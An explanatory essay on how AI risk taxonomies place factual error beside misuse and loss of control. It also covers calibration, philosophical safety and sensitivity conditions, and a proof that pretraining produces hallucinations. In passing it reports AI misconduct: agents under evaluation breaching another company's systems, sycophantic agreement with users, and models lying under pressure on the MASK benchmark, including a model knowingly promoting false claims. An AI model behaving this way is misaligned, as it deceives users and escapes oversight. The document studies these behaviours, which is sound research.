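# Epistemic reliability as a dimension of AI risk, beside misuse and loss of control

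## How AI risks are divided, and where error is placed

Epistemic reliability is the extent to which people can count on an artificial intelligence (AI) system's statements, and the beliefs it acts on, to be true or marked as uncertain. Researchers who study AI risk have mostly focused on misuse, where people do harm with AI, and loss of control, where AI systems escape human control. They give less prominence to errors that nobody intended, and they disagree about where to place them in their classifications of risk.

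A chatbot might tell a user to mix bleach with an acidic toilet cleaner, which releases chlorine gas, for any of three reasons. The user may have wanted the gas and pressed the chatbot until it gave the instruction. The chatbot may have given the instruction to further a goal of its own that its makers never chose. Or it may simply have been wrong, and answered a request for a stronger cleaner with plausible but false advice. The instruction and the gas are the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Banning malicious users, for example, would not protect someone who only wanted to clean a bathroom.

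### Models, agents and the names of the risks

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to generate, translate or summarise text. An AI agent also uses tools, creates files, acts on the web or hands work to other agents, and it pursues a goal with little or no human oversight. These definitions follow the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which assessed the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. When an agent gets a fact wrong, it acts on the error, so people have fewer chances to step in than when they read a chatbot's advice and can doubt it.

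Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. A system is misaligned when its goals conflict with those of its developers, its users or society. Loss of control occurs when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but either can occur without the other. A misaligned system may be too weak to escape human control, and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a person could deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine human control.

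Systemic risk, in their usage, comes from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy; disruption of the labour market is one example. (In the European Union's AI Act the same phrase has another meaning, large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

### Error as a malfunction

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the 2026 edition. Its classification is therefore about as close to an official one as the field has. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. Malfunctions are divided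 into "reliability challenges" and "loss of control".

Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. By this definition, the chatbot that got its chemistry wrong and the chatbot with a goal of its own have both malfunctioned. The two kinds of malfunction differ in how much must be in place before harm can happen. For loss of control, Bengio and colleagues require a system with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. A factual error requires none of these, so even a weak system doing routine work can make one.

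Reliability failures and loss of control also used to differ in evidence. Reliability failures had already caused documented harm, from fabricated legal citations to medical misdiagnoses, while loss of control was hypothetical. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. That contrast has weakened, and it is no longer accurate to call loss of control merely hypothetical. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the United Nations General Assembly, examined an incident from that summer. AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it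 had come together in a real system. It also defined loss of control more loosely, as the point when people can no longer count on being able to steer, restrain or halt an autonomous system, however difficult it would be to regain control. It did not predict that severe loss of control would follow.

In their 2026 classification, Bengio and colleagues use "reliability" for the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends, which is broader than epistemic reliability. Their list of reliability failures includes hallucination (stating a plausible falsehood without signalling doubt), faulty reasoning, failure on unfamiliar inputs, failure in the use of tools, and breakdowns among several agents working together. In one of their examples, an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. In another, a group of agents could not manage a shared resource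 because each agent's incentives conflicted with the welfare of all. Neither failure requires a false statement or belief. Epistemic reliability concerns only the failures in which a system states something false, or acts on a false assumption, without giving any warning.

Bengio and colleagues also confine their main discussion of reliability to unintended failures and keep deliberate attacks separate. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may then act against its user, to whom this looks like any other failure.

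AI risks can also be classified by field instead of intent. UN News (2026) lists the headings of a preliminary report by the United Nations panel. One covers economic implications, for example, and another covers human rights, information and democracy. Reliability shares a heading with management and governance, so the report groups it with how to run AI systems well and separates it from security.

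### Error as what the system did not know

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, names four areas of risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), with error as a separate area, and addresses two of the four. It defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it focuses on harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity.

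| Area | What happens | What drives it | In the paper's scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Yes |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | Yes |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that its outputs would do so | The real world is complex | No |
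| Structural risks | People, organisations or systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | Incentives and culture | No |

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" leaves out structural risks because the remedies often require new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot supply alone. It leaves out mistakes because its authors expected severe harm from them to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment.

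This scheme depends almost entirely on the word "know", which Shah and colleagues use in a technical sense. A system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training. A factor qualifies if researchers could train a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, to pick it up, even if the system cannot put it into words. An *extrinsic reason* lies in the outside world. Their example is a normally funny joke about death, told to a user who has not mentioned being at a funeral.

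A mistake is harm that occurs for an extrinsic reason and meets two further conditions. The user must not have asked for or intended the harm, since that would be misuse. The sequence of outputs must also be short enough that the surrounding circumstances stay roughly constant, since otherwise the risk would count as structural. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line, unaware that it needs maintenance, and causes a blackout. They also cite a real case in which an AI system took a sarcastic remark for serious advice and suggested adding glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

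On these definitions, fewer errors count as mistakes than a newcomer would expect. In a study that Shah and colleagues describe, users told a model whether they liked an argument and asked it for a comment, and its evaluation agreed with the user's view 80% of the time. Such comments can easily be false, which no developer intended. Shah and colleagues still class the behaviour as misalignment, because the model probably infers what the user feels and adjusts its verdict. Their introductory example of misalignment also involves falsehoods, in the form of confident answers that survive human scrutiny although the system "knows" that they are incorrect.

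How to classify the bleach instruction also depends on the model's internals and training. It would probably count as misalignment if a probe could find, in the model's internal activity, the information that the mixture is poisonous, and if training had rewarded brisk, helpful-sounding replies. If nothing in the model or its training carried that information, the instruction would be a mistake. Nobody who has only the transcript, including the user, can tell which it is.

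The boundary is not entirely clear, even on its own terms. A failure to recognise sarcasm seems to be at least as much a fact about the system as about the world, yet the glue example is classed as a mistake. Shah and colleagues say that their areas are "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and do not cover everything. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Their aim was to group dangers that call for similar countermeasures, and for that purpose it is reasonable to ask first whether there is an adversary to defend against.

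### The older split between accident and misuse

Both classifications developed from a simpler one. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote that AI risks were usually divided into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that people used AI unethically, most clearly when they acted from malice. Accidents were harms from systems that behaved in unintended ways, and the standard example was a factual error, in which a self-driving car misunderstands its surroundings and crashes.

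Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add structure as a third perspective, beside misuse and accident. Their example was the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped to bring on a war that few of them had sought. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a counterfactual test, which classes a risk as misuse or accident if a change in one agent's behaviour, whether a malicious user's or a careless engineer's, would have reduced it significantly, and as structural if the level of risk would have stayed about the same.

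They applied the idea to a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's brittle vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Commentators had mistaken a decision made by people under commercial pressure for a machine's error about the world. Anyone counting the harm from AI errors has to account for apparent errors like this one.

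Since 2019 the category of accidents has in effect split in two. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, divide harm that no human intended into misalignment and mistakes, and list structural risks separately. Bengio and colleagues divide malfunctions into loss of control and reliability challenges. The two divisions are not identical, but both place error in a different category from harms in which the machine itself resembles an opponent.

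The word "accident" was also disputed. One commenter on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) took the objection to be about negligence, since a catastrophe might come from carelessness, which is neither malice nor an innocent accident. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that "accident" does imply blame when a company has put a product into use, as when people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah thought the word "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. More generally, the people who built or deployed a machine may be at fault for its errors even if the machine had no bad intent.

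### What is left when nobody meant harm

Shah and colleagues sort risks by "which actor, if any, has bad intent". If a person has bad intent, the risk is misuse. If the AI system does, in their extended sense of knowing, the risk is misalignment. Error is among the remaining cases, in which no actor has bad intent. Defining error this way doesn't explain what went wrong.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, according to who or what bears primary responsibility. They don't give accidents a separate category, but list them with competitive races and corporate indifference as "risk amplifiers", which make the other risks more likely and more severe. They include "epistemic erosion" under systemic risks, by which they mean that AI-generated content makes truth hard to tell from fiction. This damages a society's ability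 to know things, and it could happen even if the AI systems themselves made no errors.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers a way to define error positively. Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions and separates intent from competency. Intent is whether somebody meant the harm, and competency is whether the system succeeded at something people do not want or failed at something they do. An AI-assisted chemical or biological attack is intentional and competent. A chatbot that recommends chlorine gas for cleaning a bathroom is neither. A poisoner whose chatbot gets the recipe wrong is a case that is intentional but not competent, which a single list of culprits hides.

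Even so, "failure" in Chin's sense covers a robot that drops a cup as well as a model that misstates a dose. Chin then analyses six catastrophic risks, none of which is named for a system's errors: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict.

Two questions remain. The first is whether error is a distinct dimension of risk, distinguishable from misuse, loss of control and a mere lack of capability, or only a name for the cases that the other categories miss. The second is whether systems that nobody misuses, and that pursue no goal of their own, could do harm on the scale that researchers fear from malicious people and out-of-control machines. Even if error is a distinct risk, the harm it could do may still be small.

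## What it means for an AI system to track the truth

Whether error is a distinct dimension of risk depends partly on what counts as its opposite. A system that is right most of the time may be right by luck, may be right about things that could hardly have been otherwise, or may give no sign of which answers to doubt. Engineers and philosophers have separate terms for these differences, and a system can have one of the properties they name while lacking another.

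### Accuracy, calibration and grounding

Accuracy is the share of a system's answers that are true. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system makes claims with 80% confidence, 80% of them are true. Capable systems can be badly calibrated. The blogger thezvi quotes an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. After trials in which teams used its November 2026 model on research problems, Anthropic judged the model highly capable of supporting literature review and computational analysis but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". The model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

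Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. System A attaches a warning to 15 of its 20 wrong answers and to none of its right ones. System B attaches no warnings. A user trusts every answer that comes without a warning.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers with a warning | 15 | 0 |
| Answers that the user trusts | 85 | 100 |
| Wrong answers that the user trusts | 5 | 20 |
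| Share of trusted answers that are wrong | 5 ÷ 85 = 5.9% | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |

The systems are equally accurate, but System B gives its user four times as many errors without a warning. System A's advantage depends on which answers it flags. If it flagged 15 answers at random, about 3 would be wrong and 12 right, leaving about 17 errors among the other 85 answers, which is still 20%. Good calibration would not be enough either. System B could be perfectly calibrated by stating 80% confidence in every answer, and the user would still not know which 20 to check.

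Some tests score an abstention, such as "I don't know", higher than a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge without web search, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts abstentions as zero. If System A abstained instead of giving warnings, it would score 80 − 5 = 75, and System B would score 80 − 20 = 60. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September, reports that on a test scored this way, the model abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error.

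An output is grounded when evidence, sources or observation support it. An answer about a patient is grounded if it accurately reports the hospital's records, but not if it is a lucky guess. A grounded answer can still be false, because the records may be wrong. Grounding in this sense differs from what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem, which is how words get their meaning other than by pointing to more words, since someone can understand every word of a rumour and still repeat it without evidence.

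### Sensitivity, adherence and modal safety

An answer can be true, and have apparently good evidence behind it, and still be right by luck. In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick tried to exclude luck from knowledge by asking what a person would have believed if the facts had been different. His account used two conditions, sensitivity and adherence. Later philosophers proposed modal safety as a replacement for sensitivity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* traces this history. Applied to an AI system and a proposition P, such as "the museum opens on Mondays", the conditions are:

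- *Sensitivity*: if P were false, the system would not state that P (¬P □→ ¬B(P)).
- *Adherence*: if P were true, the system would state that P (P □→ B(P)).
- *Modal safety*: if the system were to state that P, P would be true (B(P) □→ P).

B(P) means that the system believes or states that P, and the boxed arrow means "if this were so, that would be so". Philosophers evaluate such conditionals by considering the possible worlds, or ways things might have been, that are most like the actual one. They usually hold the method fixed, so they ask what the system would have stated using the same method.

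Truth-tracking consists of sensitivity and adherence. A system that never answers satisfies sensitivity, because it never states a falsehood, but it fails adherence. Topey, in *Saving Sensitivity*, sees compelling reason to think that adherence doesn't matter to the theory of knowledge. But for a machine that people consult, failing to give a true answer is an obvious drawback.

Modal safety (which is not "AI safety") looks like the contrapositive of sensitivity. The two would be equivalent if they were stated with an ordinary "if", but they are not equivalent when stated with "if it were". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Perhaps Olga would still have gone to the party if Boris had gone. It does not follow that Boris would have stayed away if Olga had stayed away, since he might have gone without her. Similarly, a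 language model's statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is modally safe, because the tower could not easily be anywhere else. But the statement is not sensitive, because the model would still place the tower in Paris if someone moved it after the model's training had ended.

### Honesty and consistency

Honesty is saying what one believes, so a person who sincerely repeats a false rumour is honest but inaccurate. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed *The MASK Benchmark* to measure honesty and accuracy separately. They argued that developers had often mistaken tests of accuracy for tests of honesty, so models looked more honest when they were only more accurate.

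MASK has 1,500 test items. Most concern a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the poverty rate in the United States in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers put the model under pressure to state a falsehood, for example by having it draft a press statement that would read better with a false claim. Separately, they ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two related questions. Another language model identifies what each response asserts. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the known answer.

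Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and found that lying rates varied widely. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the items and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 27%. For 27 models, they also compared the results with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. On a scale from −1 to 1, compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Models trained with more compute thus tended to be more accurate but less honest, which indicates that accuracy and honesty are different properties.

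The link between size and dishonesty has since weakened, but a model can still be accurate without being honest. In *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, one researcher reran the test with seven newer models. Accuracy still rose with compute, and most of the new models fitted the old trend in honesty, but two were far more honest than the trend predicted and were also at or near the top for accuracy. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a coding model an honesty score of about 45%, against 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models, although it had a higher net factual score than every Claude model except Mythos 5. It was more willing to follow a developer's instructions to promote claims such as the moon landing being a hoax. Its written reasoning showed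 that it recognised the claims as false and judged the request "low-harm".

The headline score on *MASK*, a public leaderboard from Scale Labs, is the share of items on which a model does not lie. Models score up to about 96%, but evasive answers and the lack of a clear belief also count in a model's favour, and together they make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. A model with no stable beliefs would score perfectly on every item that depends on its own beliefs.

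MASK is relevant to the distinction Shah and colleagues draw between misalignment and mistakes, which depends on what the system knows. They would look for that knowledge inside the model, whereas MASK is used to infer it from the model's answers to neutral questions. This method requires no access to the model's internals, but it can miss knowledge that the questions do not bring out.

Consistency is a weaker requirement than honesty or accuracy. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but answers Hamburg when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". Such a model has no view settled enough to call a belief. A model that answered Hamburg both times would be consistent and honest but still inaccurate.

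### A clock, a lottery ticket, an old model and a proof

Bertrand Russell imagined someone who checks the time at noon on a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The clock reads twelve, so the person believes, correctly, that it is noon. The belief rests on a kind of evidence that is normally good, and the clock's readings are perfectly consistent. But the belief fails sensitivity, because the clock would have read the same at five past twelve. It also fails modal safety, because the person could easily have looked a few minutes earlier or later and formed a false belief.

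Suppose someone correctly concludes from the odds alone that their lottery ticket has lost. A stated confidence of 99.99% might be perfectly calibrated, but the belief fails sensitivity, because the odds would have led them to the same belief if the ticket had won. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske's general lesson from such cases that we can learn things only from people who would not say them unless they were true. A language model can make the ticket holder's mistake. If it tells a doctor that a patient has no penicillin allergy because most patients have none, it will usually be right, but it would have said the same about an allergic patient.

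Philosophers disagree about whether the belief about the ticket is modally safe. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, holds that it is unsafe, because only a few coloured balls would have to fall differently for the ticket to win. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* describes such a belief as safe but still denies that it is knowledge. A winning draw would be very similar to the actual one but also very improbable, so whether the belief is safe depends on whether closeness is a matter of similarity or probability. Pritchard holds that someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know that the ticket lost, because such newspapers take care to print the right numbers. This would presumably hold even if misprints were more common than winning tickets.

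A language model's knowledge also ends at the cutoff date of its training information, which Anthropic gives as June 2026 for Mythos 5.1. Suppose a user asks the model in December who runs a certain company, and it cannot search the web. If the chief executive resigned in August, the model will probably name the wrong person, though honestly. If nobody resigned, it will name the right person, but it would have given the same name either way. For anything that happened after June, the model is like the stopped clock. It could more easily be wrong about a football club's manager than a country's capital, because managers change more often. Adding "as of June 2026" to the answer would help, because it makes the answer a claim about the past, which later events cannot falsify.

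Mathematical truths raise a different difficulty because they hold in every possible world. Nozick accepted that sensitivity could not apply to them, and on the simplest definition even a lucky guess at a theorem is modally safe. Pritchard's repair, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to ask whether the same method could easily have produced a false belief about some other proposition. Guessing fails this test, but a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, passes because it would have rejected an invalid proof. Topey suggests instead that impossible situations can count, as long as the thinker cannot rule them out in advance. In practice, the checker makes the result dependable even if the AI model that found the proof is not. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they meant.

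### Pritchard's argument that generative AI does not yield knowledge

Pritchard's paper, published in the journal *Synthese* in August 2026, uses modal safety to argue against trusting generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images and other content. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Trusting a source involves relying on it, and reliance is appropriate only if the source could not easily be wrong.
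2. Knowledge has a similar requirement, since a belief that could easily have been false is not knowledge.
3. Generative AI gives true information most of the time, but it is "epistemically indifferent": it is not fundamentally concerned with whether its answers are true.
4. It could therefore easily give false answers, even if it rarely does.
5. So it is untrustworthy as a source, and a belief that rests on its word alone is not knowledge.

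Pritchard illustrates the claim about reliance with a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that brings it close to failing on every jump. The parachute is reliable by its success rate, but nobody should trust it, because each time it opened it could easily have stayed shut.

Pritchard uses Johan Fredrikzon's phrase "epistemic indifference" to distinguish hallucination from ordinary human error and from lying. Experts who make a mistake are trying to be accurate, while liars say what they believe to be false. Pritchard thinks that a model which invents a source does neither. The main evidence is that the model usually concedes at once when a user points out the falsehood. A mistaken expert would not concede so readily, and a liar would have a reason to insist. Pritchard concludes that the model's standard for a good answer ranks other things above accuracy.

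A system may also describe one picture correctly and fail completely on another that looks identical to a human, because a few pixels differ. Pritchard takes this to show that the system imitates human descriptions without seeing anything. But the study cited for this effect dates from 2019, so it provides little evidence of how often today's models fail this way.

Pritchard also argues that generative AI cannot deserve the kind of trust that people place in one another. To deserve it, the AI would have to present what it believes, and Pritchard thinks it has no beliefs, any more than a thermometer does. Ren and colleagues attribute beliefs to models, but only in the limited sense of consistent answers to neutral questions. The argument from modal safety does not depend on whether AI has beliefs, since people can trust or distrust a parachute without thinking that it has any.

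The comparison with a thermometer creates a problem for Pritchard's argument, though. A thermometer is indifferent to the truth, but people learn the temperature from it because its mechanism ties the reading to the heat in the room. So indifference does not by itself make a source unsafe. The argument has to depend mostly on the record of hallucinations and on whether anything ties a model's answers to the facts.

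### Objections to the argument

One can also doubt that a parachute could easily fail on every jump yet actually fail on only 1% of them. A parachute that nearly fails every time should fail fairly often once the wind, the packing and the jumper's weight vary, as they do in normal use. One that still opens on 99 jumps out of 100 was probably not close to failing on each of them. Pritchard argues that skydivers carry a reserve parachute because they want more than a high probability of success. But a reserve also raises that probability. If two parachutes each fail 1% of the time, independently, both will fail on only about one jump in 10,000.

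Reliability and safety differ when an average hides a pattern. A model might answer 99% of all medical questions correctly but get nearly every question about one rare drug wrong, so anyone who asked about that drug would face a large risk of a false answer. Something similar can happen with a single question if a small change of wording turns a right answer into a wrong one, as in the example from Fierro and colleagues. Researchers could estimate how safe an answer is by rewording the question many times and counting how often the answer becomes false. On this reading, safety is a kind of reliability, measured over close variants of one case instead of all cases. Pritchard would probably not accept this, because he uses the lottery example to argue that something very improbable can still happen easily.

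It is also unclear how close a possible failure must be to rule out knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pritchard's definition allows a few false beliefs in nearby possible worlds but none in the very closest, while others allow none in any close world. Timothy Williamson, another leading defender of safety, holds that we cannot decide which cases are close without already judging whether the person knows. If he is right, the claim that a chatbot could easily have been wrong is not independent evidence that its users lack knowledge.

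Another possible explanation for the retractions is that models tend to agree with their users, as in the study that Shah and colleagues described. A model with this habit might retract a true answer as readily as a false one, so its retraction would not show how it had arrived at the answer. Testing this would require challenging correct answers as well as incorrect ones. If the model withdrew only the false answers, it would have some way of telling them from true ones, which is hard to reconcile with indifference to the truth. If it withdrew both equally often, its response to challenges would not track the truth, but its original answers still might.

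Ren and colleagues ran a related test on GPT-4o. After the model had answered under pressure, they removed the pressure, for instance by taking it out of its assigned role, and asked about the answer it had just given. Its replies matched the researchers' classification of the answers as honest or dishonest in 83.6% of cases, so the model seems to have had some information about which of its statements were false. But the model told these falsehoods under pressure, and a hallucination may involve no such information, for example because the model guessed when it could have abstained. MASK also tests whether a model will confirm an earlier falsehood when asked. No type of item accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies, so models do sometimes stand by their falsehoods, as Pritchard would expect of a deceiver.

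A developer might answer Pritchard by improving the system around the model. Many chatbots can search the web before they reply. In the case of the chief executive who resigned in August, a search could restore sensitivity, since an up-to-date page would name the successor. The answer's safety then depends on whether the page is right and whether the model reports it accurately. Anthropic tests for this kind of misreporting, which it calls input hallucination, and found it significantly less often in Mythos 5.1 than in earlier models.

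A check that blocks false answers does more than a search that supplies evidence. In Pritchard's terms, a main parachute and a reserve can be safe together even if neither is safe alone. A language model combined with a proof checker might be safe in the same way, at least for mathematics. Pritchard accepts that developers could make AI a trustworthy object if they fixed whatever makes it unsafe. The argument is therefore stronger against a model's unaided answers than against a product in which something else catches the errors. Most everyday claims have no equivalent of a proof checker.

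Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, goes further and rejects the safety condition itself. People who want the truth want to fit their beliefs to the facts, just as they buy shoes to fit their feet rather than cut their feet to fit their shoes. Someone who believes that a member of their department owns a Ford could make sure the belief is true by buying one, but they would not have found anything out. Piller therefore thinks knowledge does not depend on whether a particular belief would stay true in nearby worlds. The believer must instead be able to get the right answer, whatever it turns out to be, which requires sensitivity to the relevant differences. Topey makes the related point that a belief is safe if it is true and held in every nearby world, even if it does not respond to the facts at all. A program that reported "no malaria" for every patient, in a country where nobody could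 easily catch malaria, would be safe in this sense but useless as a test.

Sensitivity has problems too. I know that I do not falsely believe that I have hands. But if I did falsely believe that I have hands, I would still think that I did not falsely believe it, so my belief is insensitive. Topey uses this case to argue that the sensitivity condition needs repair, and also accepts that some sensitive beliefs are not knowledge.

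Giving up modal safety in favor of sensitivity would not justify trust in chatbots. A model that invents a source also fails sensitivity, because it cites the source even though the source does not exist. Researchers would then test a system by asking whether its answer would have changed if the facts had, instead of how easily the answer could have been false. They can do this fairly directly, for instance by altering one entry in a patient's record and asking the question again.

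### Knowledge with the help of AI

Pritchard's conclusion applies only to beliefs that rest entirely on a generative AI's word. Someone who watches for hallucinations and checks the output against independent evidence can end up with a safe belief, and so with knowledge. In Pritchard's example, a client can sensibly rely on a tax return without trusting the slapdash adviser who prepared it, because the adviser's boss regularly audits the work.

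How much checking is needed depends on the system. A user of System A who checks only the 15 answers with warnings will still accept 5 false ones, so the unmarked answers also need checking if the stakes are high. System B's output doesn't show which answers to check first. The check must also be independent of the original answer. Asking the same model the same question again mainly tests consistency, and a model that has learned a falsehood may well repeat it.

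## Why models state falsehoods confidently, and whether greater capability cures it

Real language models often behave like System B, which gave no warning with any of its 20 wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

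Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace such answers to the two stages of training. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to imitate a very large body of text. Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant, partly by rewarding good answers. They argue that errors first arise because of pretraining, and that post-training does not remove them because of how developers test their models.

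### Why a base model makes errors

A base model assigns a probability to every text it could produce, and pretraining pushes these probabilities towards the frequencies in the training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that this training leads to errors even if every statement in the data is true.

Their argument compares generating true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. Generating them includes the task of judging, because a model that produces only true statements has in effect rejected the false ones. If the training data offer no way to tell true statements about a subject from false ones, a model that keeps making statements about that subject will get some of them wrong.

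To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are true statements, which appear as often as they do in the training data. The other half are plausible falsehoods, all equally likely. The base model acts as the judge, and it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. The model's errors as a writer then have a lower limit that depends on its errors as a judge:

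err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- *err* is the base model's error rate, the probability that a statement it generates is false.
- *err_iiv* is the share of items in the Is-It-Valid test that the model misjudges. Tossing a coin would give 1/2.
- *|V|/|E|* is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
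- *δ* (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates statements that it would accept and how often those statements occur in the training data.

The proof counts the judge's two kinds of error, accepting falsehoods and rejecting true statements. Falsehoods and true statements each make up half of the test, so 2·err_iiv equals the fraction of falsehoods accepted plus the fraction of true statements rejected. The model gives every accepted falsehood a probability above 1/|E|, so if the judge accepts a tenth of all falsehoods, those falsehoods make up at least a tenth of the model's output. Suppose the judge also rejects 30% of the true statements, weighted by how often they occur. Then rejected statements make up about 30% of the model's output, give or take δ. True statements can account for very little of that 30%, because there are only |V| of them and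 the model gives each rejected one a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false.

A birthday example shows how strong the bound can be. Suppose the training data never give a certain person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is right and the others are wrong, so |V| = 1 and |E| = 364. Since 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364, the model rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore misjudges only the true items, which gives err_iiv = 1/2, and it accepts nothing, so δ = 0. The bound then puts the model's error rate at no less than 1 − 1/364 = 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%. For yes-or-no questions, |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound is uninformative, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice.

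A model can escape the bound, but only if it stops imitating its training data. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Its δ is large because it says "I don't know" far more often than the training text does. Pretraining tends to bring δ close to zero, because if a model gives the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling those probabilities down or up improves its fit to the data. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, except for base models. A small δ is a weaker condition than calibration in the usual sense, since δ compares frequencies at a single threshold instead of at every level of confidence.

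### Facts that appear only once

The unknown birthday is an extreme case, and the overall error rate depends on how many facts are like it. Nobody can directly count the facts missing from the data, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share. The share of observations that occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, then the next bird has about a one in five chance of belonging to a new species.

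The same reasoning applies to a base model. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of further birthday statements will concern birthdays that never appeared in the data. The model will get nearly all of these wrong, so its error rate on birthdays will be at least about 20%. It may well remember the birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many it never saw.

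In the full theorem, the floor is 20% minus three corrections, and it holds with at least 99% probability. The corrections are δ, 2/364 for birthdays, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If δ is zero, the floor is about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method has an error rate of at most slightly above 20%, so with enough data the floor is close to the lowest error rate such a method can achieve.

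The theorem assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that no pattern connects a person with a date. It also assumes that the training data is free of errors. Real training text contains mistakes, and models repeat some of them, which makes the true error rate higher.

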